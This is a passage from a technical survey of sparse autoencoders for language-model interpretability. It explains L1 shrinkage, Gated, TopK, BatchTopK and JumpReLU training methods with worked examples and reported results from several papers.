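A second autoencoder was trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of a wide dictionary to test whether the dictionary's latents could be broken down. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them for each direction. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

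This is good evidence that directions in a wide dictionary share recognisable components, but weaker evidence that "Einstein" is not a feature in its own right. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Bricken and colleagues point out that related features are likely to have similar directions because they should have similar effects on the model's output. A meta-SAE could therefore find the shared part even if the language model represents Einstein as a separate feature.

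#### Features that persist

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that there is an underlying set of features. They assume that every activation is a sparse sum of fixed directions, which they call atoms, and ask what a dictionary with too few latents would learn. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs in which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the $m$ most common. They prove that a well-trained dictionary of $m$ latents recovers atom $i$ whenever

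$$p_i\ge C\,T(m)$$

for some constant $C$. Common atoms therefore come first, and wider dictionaries should keep them while adding rarer ones. In the Korean example, a merged latent for Korean recipes makes the code for those recipes shorter, but other Korean text would then need a second latent to cancel out the recipe part. If both features are common and often occur apart, it is cheaper to store them separately.

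If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms that the theorem guarantees will be recovered grows only with the square root of $m$. The theorem also assumes that L0 matches the true number of active atoms and that no atom always appears with another. A second theorem covers some cases where one does, such as "short", which always appears with "starts with S". In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more atoms than the first theorem guarantees.

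Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. Principal components, which depend heavily on the data, usually shared no directions across collections, and at most 15%.

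These results do not contradict the finding that wider dictionaries contain new latents, since a dictionary can keep most of its old latents while adding others. Nor does persistence prove that a latent is an atom, because a merged latent could also persist. The sharper disagreement is about general features in very wide dictionaries. Leask and colleagues found more combinations as width increased, while Peng and colleagues predict that general features will eventually return. They followed the latent that best matched inputs starting with "a" and measured the share of inputs with each longer prefix on which it fired:

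| Latents | L0 | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The general latent developed large gaps in the dictionary with 2,048 latents and had almost none in the one with 131,072. But L0 was also four times as high in the widest dictionary. When Peng and colleagues raised L0 in the narrower dictionaries, the gaps disappeared there too. They conclude that too low an L0 may be the main cause of splitting, so the recovery in the table cannot be attributed to width alone.

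This could also explain some of the results for GPT-2 small. Leask and colleagues kept L0 between 35 and 44 while increasing the number of latents 128-fold. If that L0 was too low, training would have favoured combinations such as the one for Einstein, and a higher L0 might have separated them. These experiments don't show whether this happened, because Peng and colleagues have not tested their theory on residual streams, where each vector belongs to a single token. They also argue that large ordinary dictionaries with a suitable L0 should reduce the need for designs such as Matryoshka autoencoders, but they did not compare the two.

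Leask and colleagues recommend training several widths and choosing the one that works best for the task. This is sensible whichever side is right, as long as L0 can change with the width, because comparing widths at a single L0 could make a wide dictionary look worse than it would at an L0 that suits it.

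## Sparsity through an L1 penalty

Researchers can set the number of latents to any value they like, but the early autoencoders for language models had no such setting for L0. Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues instead added a penalty on L1 to the loss and accepted the L0 that training produced. With ReLU, latents are never negative, so L1 is simply their sum, and the loss for one activation is

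$$\mathcal L(\mathbf x)=\lVert\mathbf x-\hat{\mathbf x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf x).$$

The L1 penalty is easy to train with and sets most latents to zero. But it also lowers the values of the latents that stay active, and several later designs began as attempts to fix this.

### Why gradient descent needs a substitute for L0

A latent adds 0 to L0 if its value is zero and 1 otherwise. This function is flat except at the jump at zero, where its slope is undefined. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss, so an L0 term would have no effect on training.

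An L1 penalty has the same slope, $\lambda$, for every active latent, whether the latent's value is 3 or 0.01, so it keeps pushing an unhelpful latent down until it reaches exactly zero. A penalty on squared values does not, because its slope shrinks toward zero along with the value. If the best value without a penalty is $x$, adding $\lambda f^2$ to the squared error changes it to $x/(1+\lambda)$, which is smaller but never zero.

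Theory also supports L1 when the dictionary is known in advance and meets certain technical conditions. Minimising L1 can then recover a sparse code very accurately, and sometimes perfectly, according to *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011). At the time of the paper, little theory explained when methods that learn the dictionary succeed, so these guarantees do not carry over to sparse autoencoders.

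### Shrinkage in the one-latent case

Suppose that an autoencoder has one latent, whose direction has length one, and that an activation of length $x$ lies along this direction. The loss is

$$(x-f)^2+\lambda f .$$

Its slope is $-2(x-f)+\lambda$, which is zero at

$$f=x-\frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

If $x$ is below $\lambda/2$, the latent's best value is 0. With $x=3$ and $\lambda=1$, the best value is 2.5, even though 3 would reconstruct the activation perfectly. The loss is $0.25+2.5=2.75$ at 2.5, compared with 3 for the perfect reconstruction.

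An L0 penalty would charge $\lambda$ for an active latent regardless of its value. An active latent might as well reconstruct perfectly, for a total cost of $\lambda$, while switching it off costs $x^2$. The best choice is therefore to leave the value at $x$ if $x^2$ exceeds $\lambda$, and otherwise to set it to zero. With $\lambda=1$, the two penalties give:

| True value | Value with L1 | Share lost to L1 | Value with L0 |
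|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 17% | 3 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 33% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 63% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Researchers call this effect "shrinkage" or "feature suppression". L1 reduces every active latent by the same amount, so weaker latents lose a larger share of their value. L1 also keeps the latent with a true value of 0.8, which the L0 penalty removes. Removing that latent with L1 would require a $\lambda$ of at least 1.6, which would also reduce the latent with a true value of 3 to 2.2 or less.

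### How large shrinkage is in trained dictionaries

In *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, a researcher supervised by Lee Sharkey trained L1 autoencoders with 2,048 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-70M. The penalty corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 1 in the formula above, so an isolated latent should lose about 0.5. The post compares the length of each reconstruction with the length of the original activation:

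| Layer | L0 | Average length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 17 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 46 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 39 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 81 | 1.00 |

Reconstructions were 11–16% too short in the first five layers and almost exactly the right length in the last.

However, not all of this gap is shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) show in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that an imperfect autoencoder produces short reconstructions even if it estimates every value correctly. If it misses features that make up 20% of the activations' squared length, its reconstructions have only $\sqrt{0.8}\approx0.89$ of the original length. They therefore calculate the factor by which all reconstructions should be multiplied to minimise the squared error. A factor above 1 indicates shrinkage. L1 autoencoders had factors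 above 1 in both a one-layer model and Pythia-2.8B, and in the one-layer model the factor grew as $\lambda$ increased.

Two papers report greater shrinkage when the code is very sparse. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) report that L1 autoencoders for Pythia-70M lost up to about 25% of magnitude at an L0 of 22. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) measured shrinkage more directly in a toy network that squeezes 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions. Bal kept the same latents active on each input and recalculated their values to minimise reconstruction error. The values rose by 22.5% on average in an L1 autoencoder with an L0 of about 4, but changed by only 0.05% in an autoencoder that keeps the four largest latents and has no L1 penalty. The penalty is therefore the likely cause of the shrinkage.

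### When L1 prefers the longer code

Shrinkage would matter less if L1 at least chose the same latents as L0, but it does not always do so. Suppose that the activation is $(0,1,0)$ and that the dictionary contains five directions of length one. Two of them point in nearly opposite directions:

$$\mathbf a_1=(0.995,\,0.1,\,0),\qquad \mathbf a_2=(-0.995,\,0.1,\,0).$$

The other three are at right angles to one another, and each is about 55 degrees from the activation:

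$$\mathbf b_1=(0.816,\,0.577,\,0),\quad \mathbf b_2=(-0.408,\,0.577,\,0.707),\quad \mathbf b_3=(-0.408,\,0.577,\,-0.707).$$

Either group can reproduce the activation, up to rounding:

| Code | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| $5\mathbf a_1+5\mathbf a_2$ | 2 | 10 |
| $0.577\,(\mathbf b_1+\mathbf b_2+\mathbf b_3)$ | 3 | 1.73 |

L0 is lower for the pair, but L1 is much lower for the group of three. Choosing the group of three is often sensible, because a code made of large values that nearly cancel can change a lot when the activation changes slightly. For example, if the activation grew from $(0,1,0)$ to $(0,1.1,0)$, both values in the pair would have to rise by 0.5. But if the language model used $\mathbf a_1$ and $\mathbf a_2$ as features, an L1 penalty would lead to the wrong code, which would also have a higher L0.

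Disagreements are most likely when many directions overlap. A classical result is that L1 reliably selects the right latents only if the directions that should be inactive are not too correlated with those that should be active. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that the overcomplete dictionaries of language models inevitably violate this condition.

### Practical consequences

Nobody can calculate in advance which $\lambda$ will produce a given L0, so researchers train several autoencoders and compare them. In Bal's toy model, $\lambda$ values of 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 gave L0 values of 14.7, 10.7, 7.9 and 4.4. Raising $\lambda$ 33-fold reduced L0 by only 70%. The $\lambda$ needed for a given L0 also varies between layers. The Pythia-70M dictionaries in the table above all used the same penalty, yet their L0 ranged from 13 to 81.

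Settings are hard to reuse partly because activations differ in length. For their larger models, Rajamanoharan and colleagues made reuse easier by dividing the squared error by the average squared length of the activations.

Most L1 autoencoders keep every dictionary direction at length one, so that training cannot shrink the penalty by lengthening them. Researchers at Anthropic later used a penalty that includes the length instead:

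$$\lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf x)\,\lVert\mathbf d_i\rVert_2 .$$

If the L1 penalty applies to the product of a latent's activation and the length of its decoder direction, halving the activation and doubling the length doesn't lower the penalty. Another option is to limit each direction's length to at most one, which can help distinguish useful directions from useless ones.

#### Lingering weak activations

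Switching off a latent with a value of 0.01 lowers L0 by 1 but L1 by only 0.01. L1 pushes this latent towards zero as hard as it pushes a strong one, but the latent stays on if it reduces the reconstruction loss by more than the small penalty it adds. A more negative encoder bias would turn it off, but would also lower its value when its feature is really present. L1 autoencoders therefore tend to have many weakly active latents, which raises their L0.

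Rajamanoharan and colleagues discarded the encoders of trained autoencoders and used a greedy search to find codes with a chosen L0. Even when the search could use only about ten latents per activation, dictionaries trained at an L0 of around 100 preserved the language model's performance better than dictionaries trained at around 10. The researchers suggest that L0 may be a noisy measure for L1 autoencoders because of latents that activate only faintly. Another possible explanation is that a strong L1 penalty makes the dictionary's directions worse. Either way, the dictionary with the sparsest codes during training may not be the best one for finding sparse codes later.

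### Gated autoencoders

In an ordinary L1 autoencoder, a latent's value determines both whether the latent is active and how strong it is. The penalty is useful for the first decision but distorts the second. Rajamanoharan and colleagues separate the two in what they call a Gated autoencoder. Its encoder first computes a gate value for each latent:

$$\boldsymbol\pi(\mathbf x)=W_{\text{gate}}(\mathbf x-\mathbf b_{\text{dec}})+\mathbf b_{\text{gate}}.$$

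A latent is active only if its gate value is positive. A parallel path computes its magnitude, and the code is

$$\tilde{\mathbf f}(\mathbf x)=\mathbb 1[\boldsymbol\pi(\mathbf x)>0]\odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(\mathbf x-\mathbf b_{\text{dec}})+\mathbf b_{\text{mag}}\big).$$

Here $\mathbb 1$ is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Separate matrices would double the size of the encoder, so each row of $W_{\text{mag}}$ is the matching row of $W_{\text{gate}}$ times a learned positive number. This design has only two more parameters per latent than an ordinary autoencoder, which adds 32,768 to the roughly 75.5 million in the earlier example with 16,384 latents.

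#### The loss

The on-off decision raises the same difficulty as L0, because it has no useful slope. The gate would therefore learn nothing from the main reconstruction error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues solve this by training the gate values as if they belonged to an ordinary L1 autoencoder:

$$\mathcal L=\lVert\mathbf x-\hat{\mathbf x}(\tilde{\mathbf f})\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathrm{ReLU}(\boldsymbol\pi)\rVert_1+\lVert\mathbf x-\hat{\mathbf x}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\boldsymbol\pi))\rVert_2^2 .$$

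The first term is the error of the actual reconstruction. The second penalizes the gate values to make them sparse, and the third is the error when those values are used to reconstruct the activation. Without the third term, the penalty would close all the gates. The third term uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken gate values cannot affect the dictionary directions.

The one-latent case shows how this removes shrinkage. With a true value of 3 and $\lambda=1$, the best gate value is still 2.5. Since this is positive, the latent is active, and the magnitude path, which has no penalty, returns 3. The gate can compute its value with a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.5, so it closes when the true value falls below 0.5. With the shared rows, the whole encoder is equivalent to a single layer followed by a JumpReLU, which outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged.

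But the gate still selects latents by their L1 penalty, so it would tend to choose the three-direction code in the earlier example. It also still needs a $\lambda$ that gives the desired L0.

#### Results

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated and L1 autoencoders on MLP, attention and residual stream activations from a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. Computing the Gated loss involves running the decoder twice and takes 50% more computation per training step, so they gave the L1 autoencoders 50% more latents. Even so, at many sites the Gated autoencoders preserved the language model's performance equally well with about half the L0. They did better at every site in Pythia-2.8B and at all but one of the MLP output and residual stream sites in Gemma-7B. Their reconstructions were also almost unbiased in size.

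Better reconstruction did not clearly make the latents easier to understand. The researchers and some of their colleagues rated whether each of 342 latents was interpretable, mostly without knowing which design it came from. They scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2. Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, and a separate test for an advantage was inconclusive ($p=0.06$).

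Rajamanoharan and colleagues also removed parts of the design one at a time on the one-layer model. Letting the gate's reconstruction term train the decoder made results worse, which supports protecting the dictionary from the penalty. Giving the gate and magnitude paths entirely separate matrices did not improve results, so sharing them saves memory with no apparent loss in performance.

### Correcting the values after training

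A fix that takes less compute leaves the trained encoder unchanged and multiplies each latent by its own correction factor. This changes the latents' values but not which latents are active. *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs* describes learning these factors without a sparsity penalty. In Pythia-70M, the factors reduced the reconstruction error by an average of 6% and reversed 16% of the damage that the autoencoders did to the model's predictions. Training the decoder as well raised these figures to 9% and 24%. Continuing the original training on the same amount of text had almost no effect, while training the encoder without a penalty made far more latents active.

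With the decoder included, the correction closed between 45% and 80% of the gap in length in the first five layers. The rest of the gap may come from features the encoder missed. Weakly active latents needed larger correction factors, as the one-latent calculation predicts. Latents that fired often also needed larger factors, which the calculation does not predict. In that calculation, making a feature rarer reduces its contributions to the reconstruction error and the penalty by the same proportion.

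A single multiplier also cannot fully correct a latent whose strength varies. If the latent's true values are 3 and 1, an L1 penalty with $\lambda=1$ reduces them to 2.5 and 0.5. Restoring the first value takes a factor of 1.2 and restoring the second takes a factor of 2, but adding 0.5 whenever the latent is active restores both.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested a version that learns both a factor and a shift for each latent of a frozen L1 autoencoder. On the one-layer model, it eliminated shrinkage but achieved only a small part of the Gated design's advantage. The rest of that advantage must come from better encoder and decoder directions. This is strong evidence that L1 causes harm beyond shrinking values, and that at least some of this harm must be prevented during training.

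Bal's correction seems more successful because it removed 91% of the reconstruction error in the toy model, but a toy network with known features is much easier to reconstruct than a language model. Bal also recalculated the values separately for each activation, whereas a fixed factor and shift are the same for every activation.

### Smooth penalties closer to L0

Another approach is to keep ReLU but replace L1 with a smooth function that rises steeply near zero and then levels off. Strong latents then cost little more than moderately strong ones, as they would under L0. One such function is

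$$\lambda\sum_i\frac{f_i}{f_i+\epsilon},$$

where a smaller $\epsilon$ gives a closer approximation to L0. With $\lambda=1$ and $\epsilon=0.2$, a latent with a true value of 3 settles at about 2.99 instead of 2.5. The best value for a latent with a true value of 0.8 is zero, so the penalty also removes the weak latent that L1 keeps.

The disadvantage is that a penalty closer to L0 is also harder to optimize, because gradient descent can get stuck. For example, if a latent has a true value of 1.5 but starts close to zero, leaving it off gives a loss of 2.25, and turning it on would lower the total loss to about 0.88. But near zero, the penalty pushes the value down with a slope of 5, while the reconstruction error pulls it up with a slope of only 3, so the latent stays off. The L1 penalty has a slope of only 1, so the latent would turn on and settle at 1.

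Researchers at Anthropic tried a similar penalty based on the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which rises from 0 and levels off at 1. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* cites their experiments as a reminder that the sparsity-reconstruction curve has limits.

#### Adaptive L1

Chaudhry and colleagues keep an L1 penalty but give each latent its own weight, and they add a small penalty on squared values to make training more stable:

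$$\lambda_1\sum_i w_i f_i+\lambda_2\sum_i f_i^2 .$$

The weight depends on the latent's recent average value $\bar f_i$, compared with the average $\bar f_{\text{ref}}$ for the most active 5% of latents:

$$w_i=\sqrt{\bar f_{\text{ref}}/\bar f_i},$$

with limits of 0.01 and 10. A latent with a quarter of the reference average gets a weight of 2, and one with four times the reference average gets a weight of 0.5. All weights start at 1 and change gradually after an initial phase, because otherwise the penalty could eliminate latents that were merely slow to develop.

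Established latents are meant to hardly shrink. But the average includes every token on which the latent is inactive, so a rare feature can receive a heavy penalty even if it is strong whenever it occurs.

The method reduces the number of dead latents, which was its main purpose, but does not eliminate shrinkage. On Pythia-70M at an L0 of about 128, it scored 0.876 on a measure where 1 means no loss of magnitude, while TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents, scored 0.954. Shrinkage may not explain all of this difference, because missing features can also make reconstructions shorter, and the adaptive method explained less of the variance in the activations (85% compared with 90%). On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap in variance explained was larger, with 47% for the adaptive method and 66% for TopK at a similar L0.

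### L1 in 2025 and 2026

Methods that control L0 more directly, such as TopK and JumpReLU, have largely replaced L1 in new large-scale releases. L1 remains common as a baseline and in theoretical research on sparse autoencoders. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* still varied $\lambda$ to control sparsity in 2025, and Chaudhry and colleagues developed their adaptive version in 2026. Older L1 dictionaries are also still in use. In 2026, Bal chose to test an autoencoder for GPT-2 small from a set that Joseph Bloom had trained with an L1 penalty and released in 2024.

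The newer methods reconstruct activations better at a given L0, but *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that none is clearly best on practical tasks. The choice of L0 can matter as much as the choice between L1 and its replacements. In Bal's toy model, an L1 autoencoder with an L0 of about 4 recovered 77% of the features the network represented, while TopK recovered all of them. With an L0 of 9 for TopK and about 11 for L1, each recovered only 23%.

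## Setting sparsity directly: TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

With an L1 penalty, researchers choose $\lambda$ and find out after training which L0 it gives. Three newer designs control the number of active latents more directly. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents on every token, BatchTopK fixes the average number over a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. All three start from the pre-activations $\boldsymbol\pi(\mathbf x)$, the values the encoder computes for the latents before applying an activation function.

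TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU differ in which pre-activations they set to zero. They leave the rest unchanged, so selecting latents does not in itself shrink their values.

### One table, three selections

Suppose an autoencoder has five latents and the batch contains two tokens. Token A might be a technical term and token B a comma. The encoder gives these pre-activations:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 |
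|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Token B | 0.4 | −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The methods then keep different latents:

| Method | Setting | Active on A | Active on B | Average L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | none | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| TopK | $k=2$ | 1, 2 | 3, 5 | 2 |
| BatchTopK | $k=2$ | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 2 |
| JumpReLU | thresholds 1.0, 1.0, 1.5, 0.8, 0.5 | 1, 2, 3 | 5 | 2 |

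TopK activates two latents on each token. BatchTopK and JumpReLU both activate three on token A and one on token B, but the latent on B is different for each method.

### TopK

Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey proposed the k-sparse autoencoder in 2013, and Gao and colleagues applied it to large language models in 2024. The code and the loss are

$$\mathbf f=\mathrm{TopK}(\boldsymbol\pi(\mathbf x)),\qquad \mathcal L=\lVert\mathbf x-\hat{\mathbf x}\rVert_2^2,$$

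where TopK sets all but the $k$ largest pre-activations to zero. The loss needs no sparsity penalty because the activation function already fixes L0.

Only the surviving latents receive a gradient. On token A, training adjusts the encoder rows and decoder directions of latents 1 and 2, as well as the decoder bias. Latent 3 gets no gradient, even though its pre-activation is 1.8. The selection itself has no gradient and changes only as the encoder's weights change. A latent that never reaches the top $k$ would never be trained, so Gao and colleagues add an auxiliary loss for such latents.

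Removing the encoder bias slowed training slightly but did not affect the final error. Gao and colleagues point out that without the bias, TopK is the same as applying a threshold that changes with every token so that exactly $k$ latents exceed it. In the example, this threshold lies between 1.8 and 2.5 for token A and between 0.4 and 0.7 for token B.

#### Tests of the latent values

To check for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues froze the decoder and the choice of active latents, then found the non-negative activations that minimized reconstruction error. For L1 autoencoders, these activations were on average higher than the encoder's. For TopK autoencoders, the corrections were smaller and were not biased up or down. Correcting the activations closed only part of the error gap between the two designs, so TopK autoencoders must also have selected better latents or learned better decoder directions.

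TopK also seems to remove many of the faint activations that L1 leaves behind. Gao and colleagues automatically described each latent with short token patterns, some with wildcards, and tested the patterns on other text. At the same width and a similar L0, the patterns' recall (the share of a latent's activations they matched) was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK as for L1. Their precision was slightly lower, just over 0.9 times the L1 figure. These patterns can only describe simple latents, so the test gives little evidence about latents for abstract concepts.

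#### Changing k

Researchers can also use a different $k$ after training, within limits. In an earlier version of their paper, Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction kept improving for values slightly above the training $k$ and then became much worse. They describe this as a kind of overfitting to $k$. Adding a second loss term for a larger code solved the problem:

$$\mathcal L(k)+\tfrac18\,\mathcal L(4k).$$

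The resulting autoencoders were slightly worse at $k$ itself, but they worked over the whole range of values tested. They also worked equally well with a fixed threshold in place of TopK. An ordinary TopK autoencoder works with a fixed threshold only if the threshold gives a lower L0 than in training.

Some researchers vary $k$ during training instead. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained TopK autoencoders with 65,536 latents on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. To keep training stable, they lowered $k$ from 200 to 20 over the first half of the first epoch.

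The main objection to TopK is that it uses the same number of latents for every token, whether a comma or a technical term. Gao and colleagues themselves thought this was probably suboptimal and would have preferred to fix only the average number of latents per token.

### BatchTopK

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, made that change. For a batch of $b$ tokens and a dictionary of $m$ latents, they put all the pre-activations in one table $U$ with $b$ rows and $m$ columns and keep the $bk$ largest entries:

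$$F=U\odot\mathbb 1[U\ge\tau],\qquad \tau=\text{the } bk\text{-th largest entry of } U .$$

In the example, $bk$ is 4 and $\tau$ is 1.2. A batch in their experiments had 4,096 tokens, so with 12,288 latents and $k=32$ the function keeps 131,072 of about 50 million entries. As in TopK, the loss is the reconstruction error plus the auxiliary term, and only the entries that are kept pass on a gradient.

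*Priors in Time* (2025) explains the difference between TopK and BatchTopK in terms of optimization. It treats TopK as a separate limit on each token, so one more active latent can be worth much more on some tokens than on others. BatchTopK has a single limit for the batch, so an additional active latent carries the same penalty on every token.

If the dictionary directions are at right angles and the pre-activations are correct, dropping a latent adds the square of its value to the error. In the example, TopK drops latent 3 on token A, which adds $1.8^2=3.24$, and keeps latent 5 on token B, which avoids adding only $0.7^2=0.49$. BatchTopK keeps latent 3 on token A and drops latent 5 on token B, so its total error is 2.75 lower at the same average L0.

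The average does not have to be a whole number. In one toy experiment, *Sparse but Wrong* sets L0 to 1.8, which in a batch of 500 inputs means keeping 900 values.

#### From a batch to a single threshold

During training, the code for a token depends on the other tokens in the batch. If token B shared a batch with a token that had four pre-activations above 1.2, no latent would be active on B. This would be unacceptable in later use, where the same activation should always give the same code. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the batch selection with a fixed threshold after training:

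$$\theta=\mathbb E_{\text{batches}}\big[\min\{F_{ij}: F_{ij}>0\}\big].$$

The BatchTopK threshold is the average of the smallest surviving values from several batches. If three batches gave 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, the threshold would be 1.0, and the two tokens in the example would keep the same latents as before. With this fixed threshold, the autoencoder can process tokens one at a time. But the average L0 is no longer fixed at $k$ and may drift on text that differs from the training data.

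The number of active latents varies widely between tokens. One of Bussmann and colleagues' autoencoders used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were beginning-of-text markers, which carry little information.

BatchTopK remains in common use. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for every autoencoder it trains, and *VFUSE* (2026) uses it to look for latents related to virulence. Both replace BatchTopK with a single threshold after training.

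### JumpReLU

A single threshold treats all latents alike, although their pre-activations may not be equally reliable. Latent 3 might often have a pre-activation around 1 merely because of interference from other features, so that 1.2 on token B is a false alarm. Latent 5 might rarely exceed 0.5 unless its own feature is present. JumpReLU can handle both cases because each latent has its own threshold $\theta_i$:

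$$f_i=\begin{cases}\pi_i & \text{if } \pi_i>\theta_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Unlike a more negative encoder bias, the threshold does not lower the values that exceed it. Gated autoencoders with shared weights compute the same function but train the gate with an L1 penalty. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, penalize L0 itself:

$$\mathcal L=\lVert\mathbf x-\hat{\mathbf x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf f\rVert_0 .$$

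#### A gradient for the thresholds

The thresholds raise the same difficulty as L0, because on a single token a small move usually changes nothing and gives gradient descent no slope to follow. But the average loss over all tokens changes smoothly, because raising a threshold a little switches the latent off on a small share of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues calculate the slope of this average:

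$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb E[\mathcal L]}{\partial\theta_i}=\Big(\mathbb E\big[I_i\mid\pi_i=\theta_i\big]-\lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i),\qquad I_i=2\theta_i\,\mathbf d_i\cdot(\mathbf x-\hat{\mathbf x}).$$

The factor $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, which determines how many tokens a small change in the threshold affects. In the brackets, the first term is the reconstruction error added by switching the latent off on one of these tokens, and $\lambda$ is the resulting reduction in the penalty.

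For a latent that does not overlap with any other and whose pre-activation is correct, the added error is $\theta_i^2$. If $\theta_i^2$ is less than $\lambda$, the slope is negative and training raises the threshold; if it is greater, training lowers the threshold. The threshold therefore settles at $\sqrt\lambda$, which is the optimal cutoff under an L0 penalty in the one-latent case.

Few pre-activations lie exactly at the threshold, so training uses those within a band of width $\varepsilon$ around it. With $N$ tokens in the batch, the estimated slope is

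$$\frac1{N\varepsilon}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{N}\big(I_i(\mathbf x_\alpha)-\lambda\big)\,\mathbb 1\Big[\,|\pi_i(\mathbf x_\alpha)-\theta_i|<\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big].$$

If the band in the example is 0.5 wide, only two thresholds receive a gradient. Latent 4 has a pre-activation of 0.6 on token A, close to its threshold of 0.8, and latent 5 has a pre-activation of 0.7 on token B, close to its threshold of 0.5. Each of the other thresholds stays the same until a pre-activation of its latent falls within the band around it.

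In code, this means replacing the zero slope of the jump with an invented one inside the band, a technique called a straight-through estimator. A very narrow band contains few tokens, which makes the estimate noisy, while a wide one includes tokens too far from the threshold to be representative. Rajamanoharan and colleagues scale the activations to an average squared length of 1 and use a band of 0.001, which worked well across several models, layers and sites. Other ways of weighting tokens near the threshold gave similar results in their tests.

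The L0 penalty trains only the thresholds. The encoder, decoder and biases learn from the reconstruction error alone, through the latents that are active, much as they do in TopK. After training, the thresholds stay fixed and the autoencoder runs exactly as before. JumpReLU also avoids the partial sort that TopK needs to find the largest values.

#### Aiming for a chosen L0

With the standard loss, researchers still have to find a $\lambda$ that gives the L0 they want. Bussmann and colleagues regard this as a major drawback compared with BatchTopK. But Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tried a penalty that increases as L0 moves away from a target in either direction:

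$$\lambda\left(\frac{\lVert\mathbf f\rVert_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}}-1\right)^2 .$$

On the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, this gave L0 values close to their targets and a similar sparsity-reconstruction curve. JumpReLU can therefore be trained without searching for $\lambda$, although the comparisons below use the standard loss.

### Anthropic's tanh penalty

Anthropic published another way to train JumpReLU autoencoders in January 2025. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) replace the L0 penalty with

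$$\lambda_S\sum_i\tanh\big(4\,f_i\,\lVert\mathbf d_i\rVert_2\big).$$

If a latent's direction has length one, a value of 0.1 adds 0.38 to the sum, 0.5 adds 0.96, and anything above 1 adds almost exactly 1. The sum is therefore close to a count of the active latents, except for very weak ones. The penalty hardly shrinks strong latents. Anthropic had already tried a tanh penalty with this property on ordinary ReLU autoencoders, and the main addition here is the thresholds.

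This penalty, unlike the L0 penalty, has a nonzero gradient with respect to the latent's value, so it also trains the encoder. A weakly active latent can then become inactive either because its pre-activation falls or because its threshold rises.

The band around the threshold is also much wider. Anthropic scales activations to an average length of $\sqrt n$, where $n is the number of entries in each activation, and sets $\varepsilon$ to 2. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 entries, which gives an average length of 48. Relative to that length, the band is about 40 times as wide as in *Jumping Ahead*. The wider band lets many more tokens contribute to each threshold's gradient but makes the estimate less exact. The coefficient $\lambda_S$ rises steadily over training from zero to its final value, typically 20. Anthropic offers these settings as a starting point and had not tested all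 of them separately.

Researchers outside Anthropic at first paid little attention to the company's JumpReLU training method, according to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a LessWrong post connected with the research for *Sparse but Wrong*. The post describes the original JumpReLU training method as very hard to use. L0 barely fell during the first billion tokens, changing the penalty coefficient seemed to have no effect until then, and a successful run took about 2 billion tokens. The original method also never worked on toy models. Anthropic's version worked on toy models and needed far fewer tokens, and L0 responded to the coefficient much as it does with an L1 penalty.

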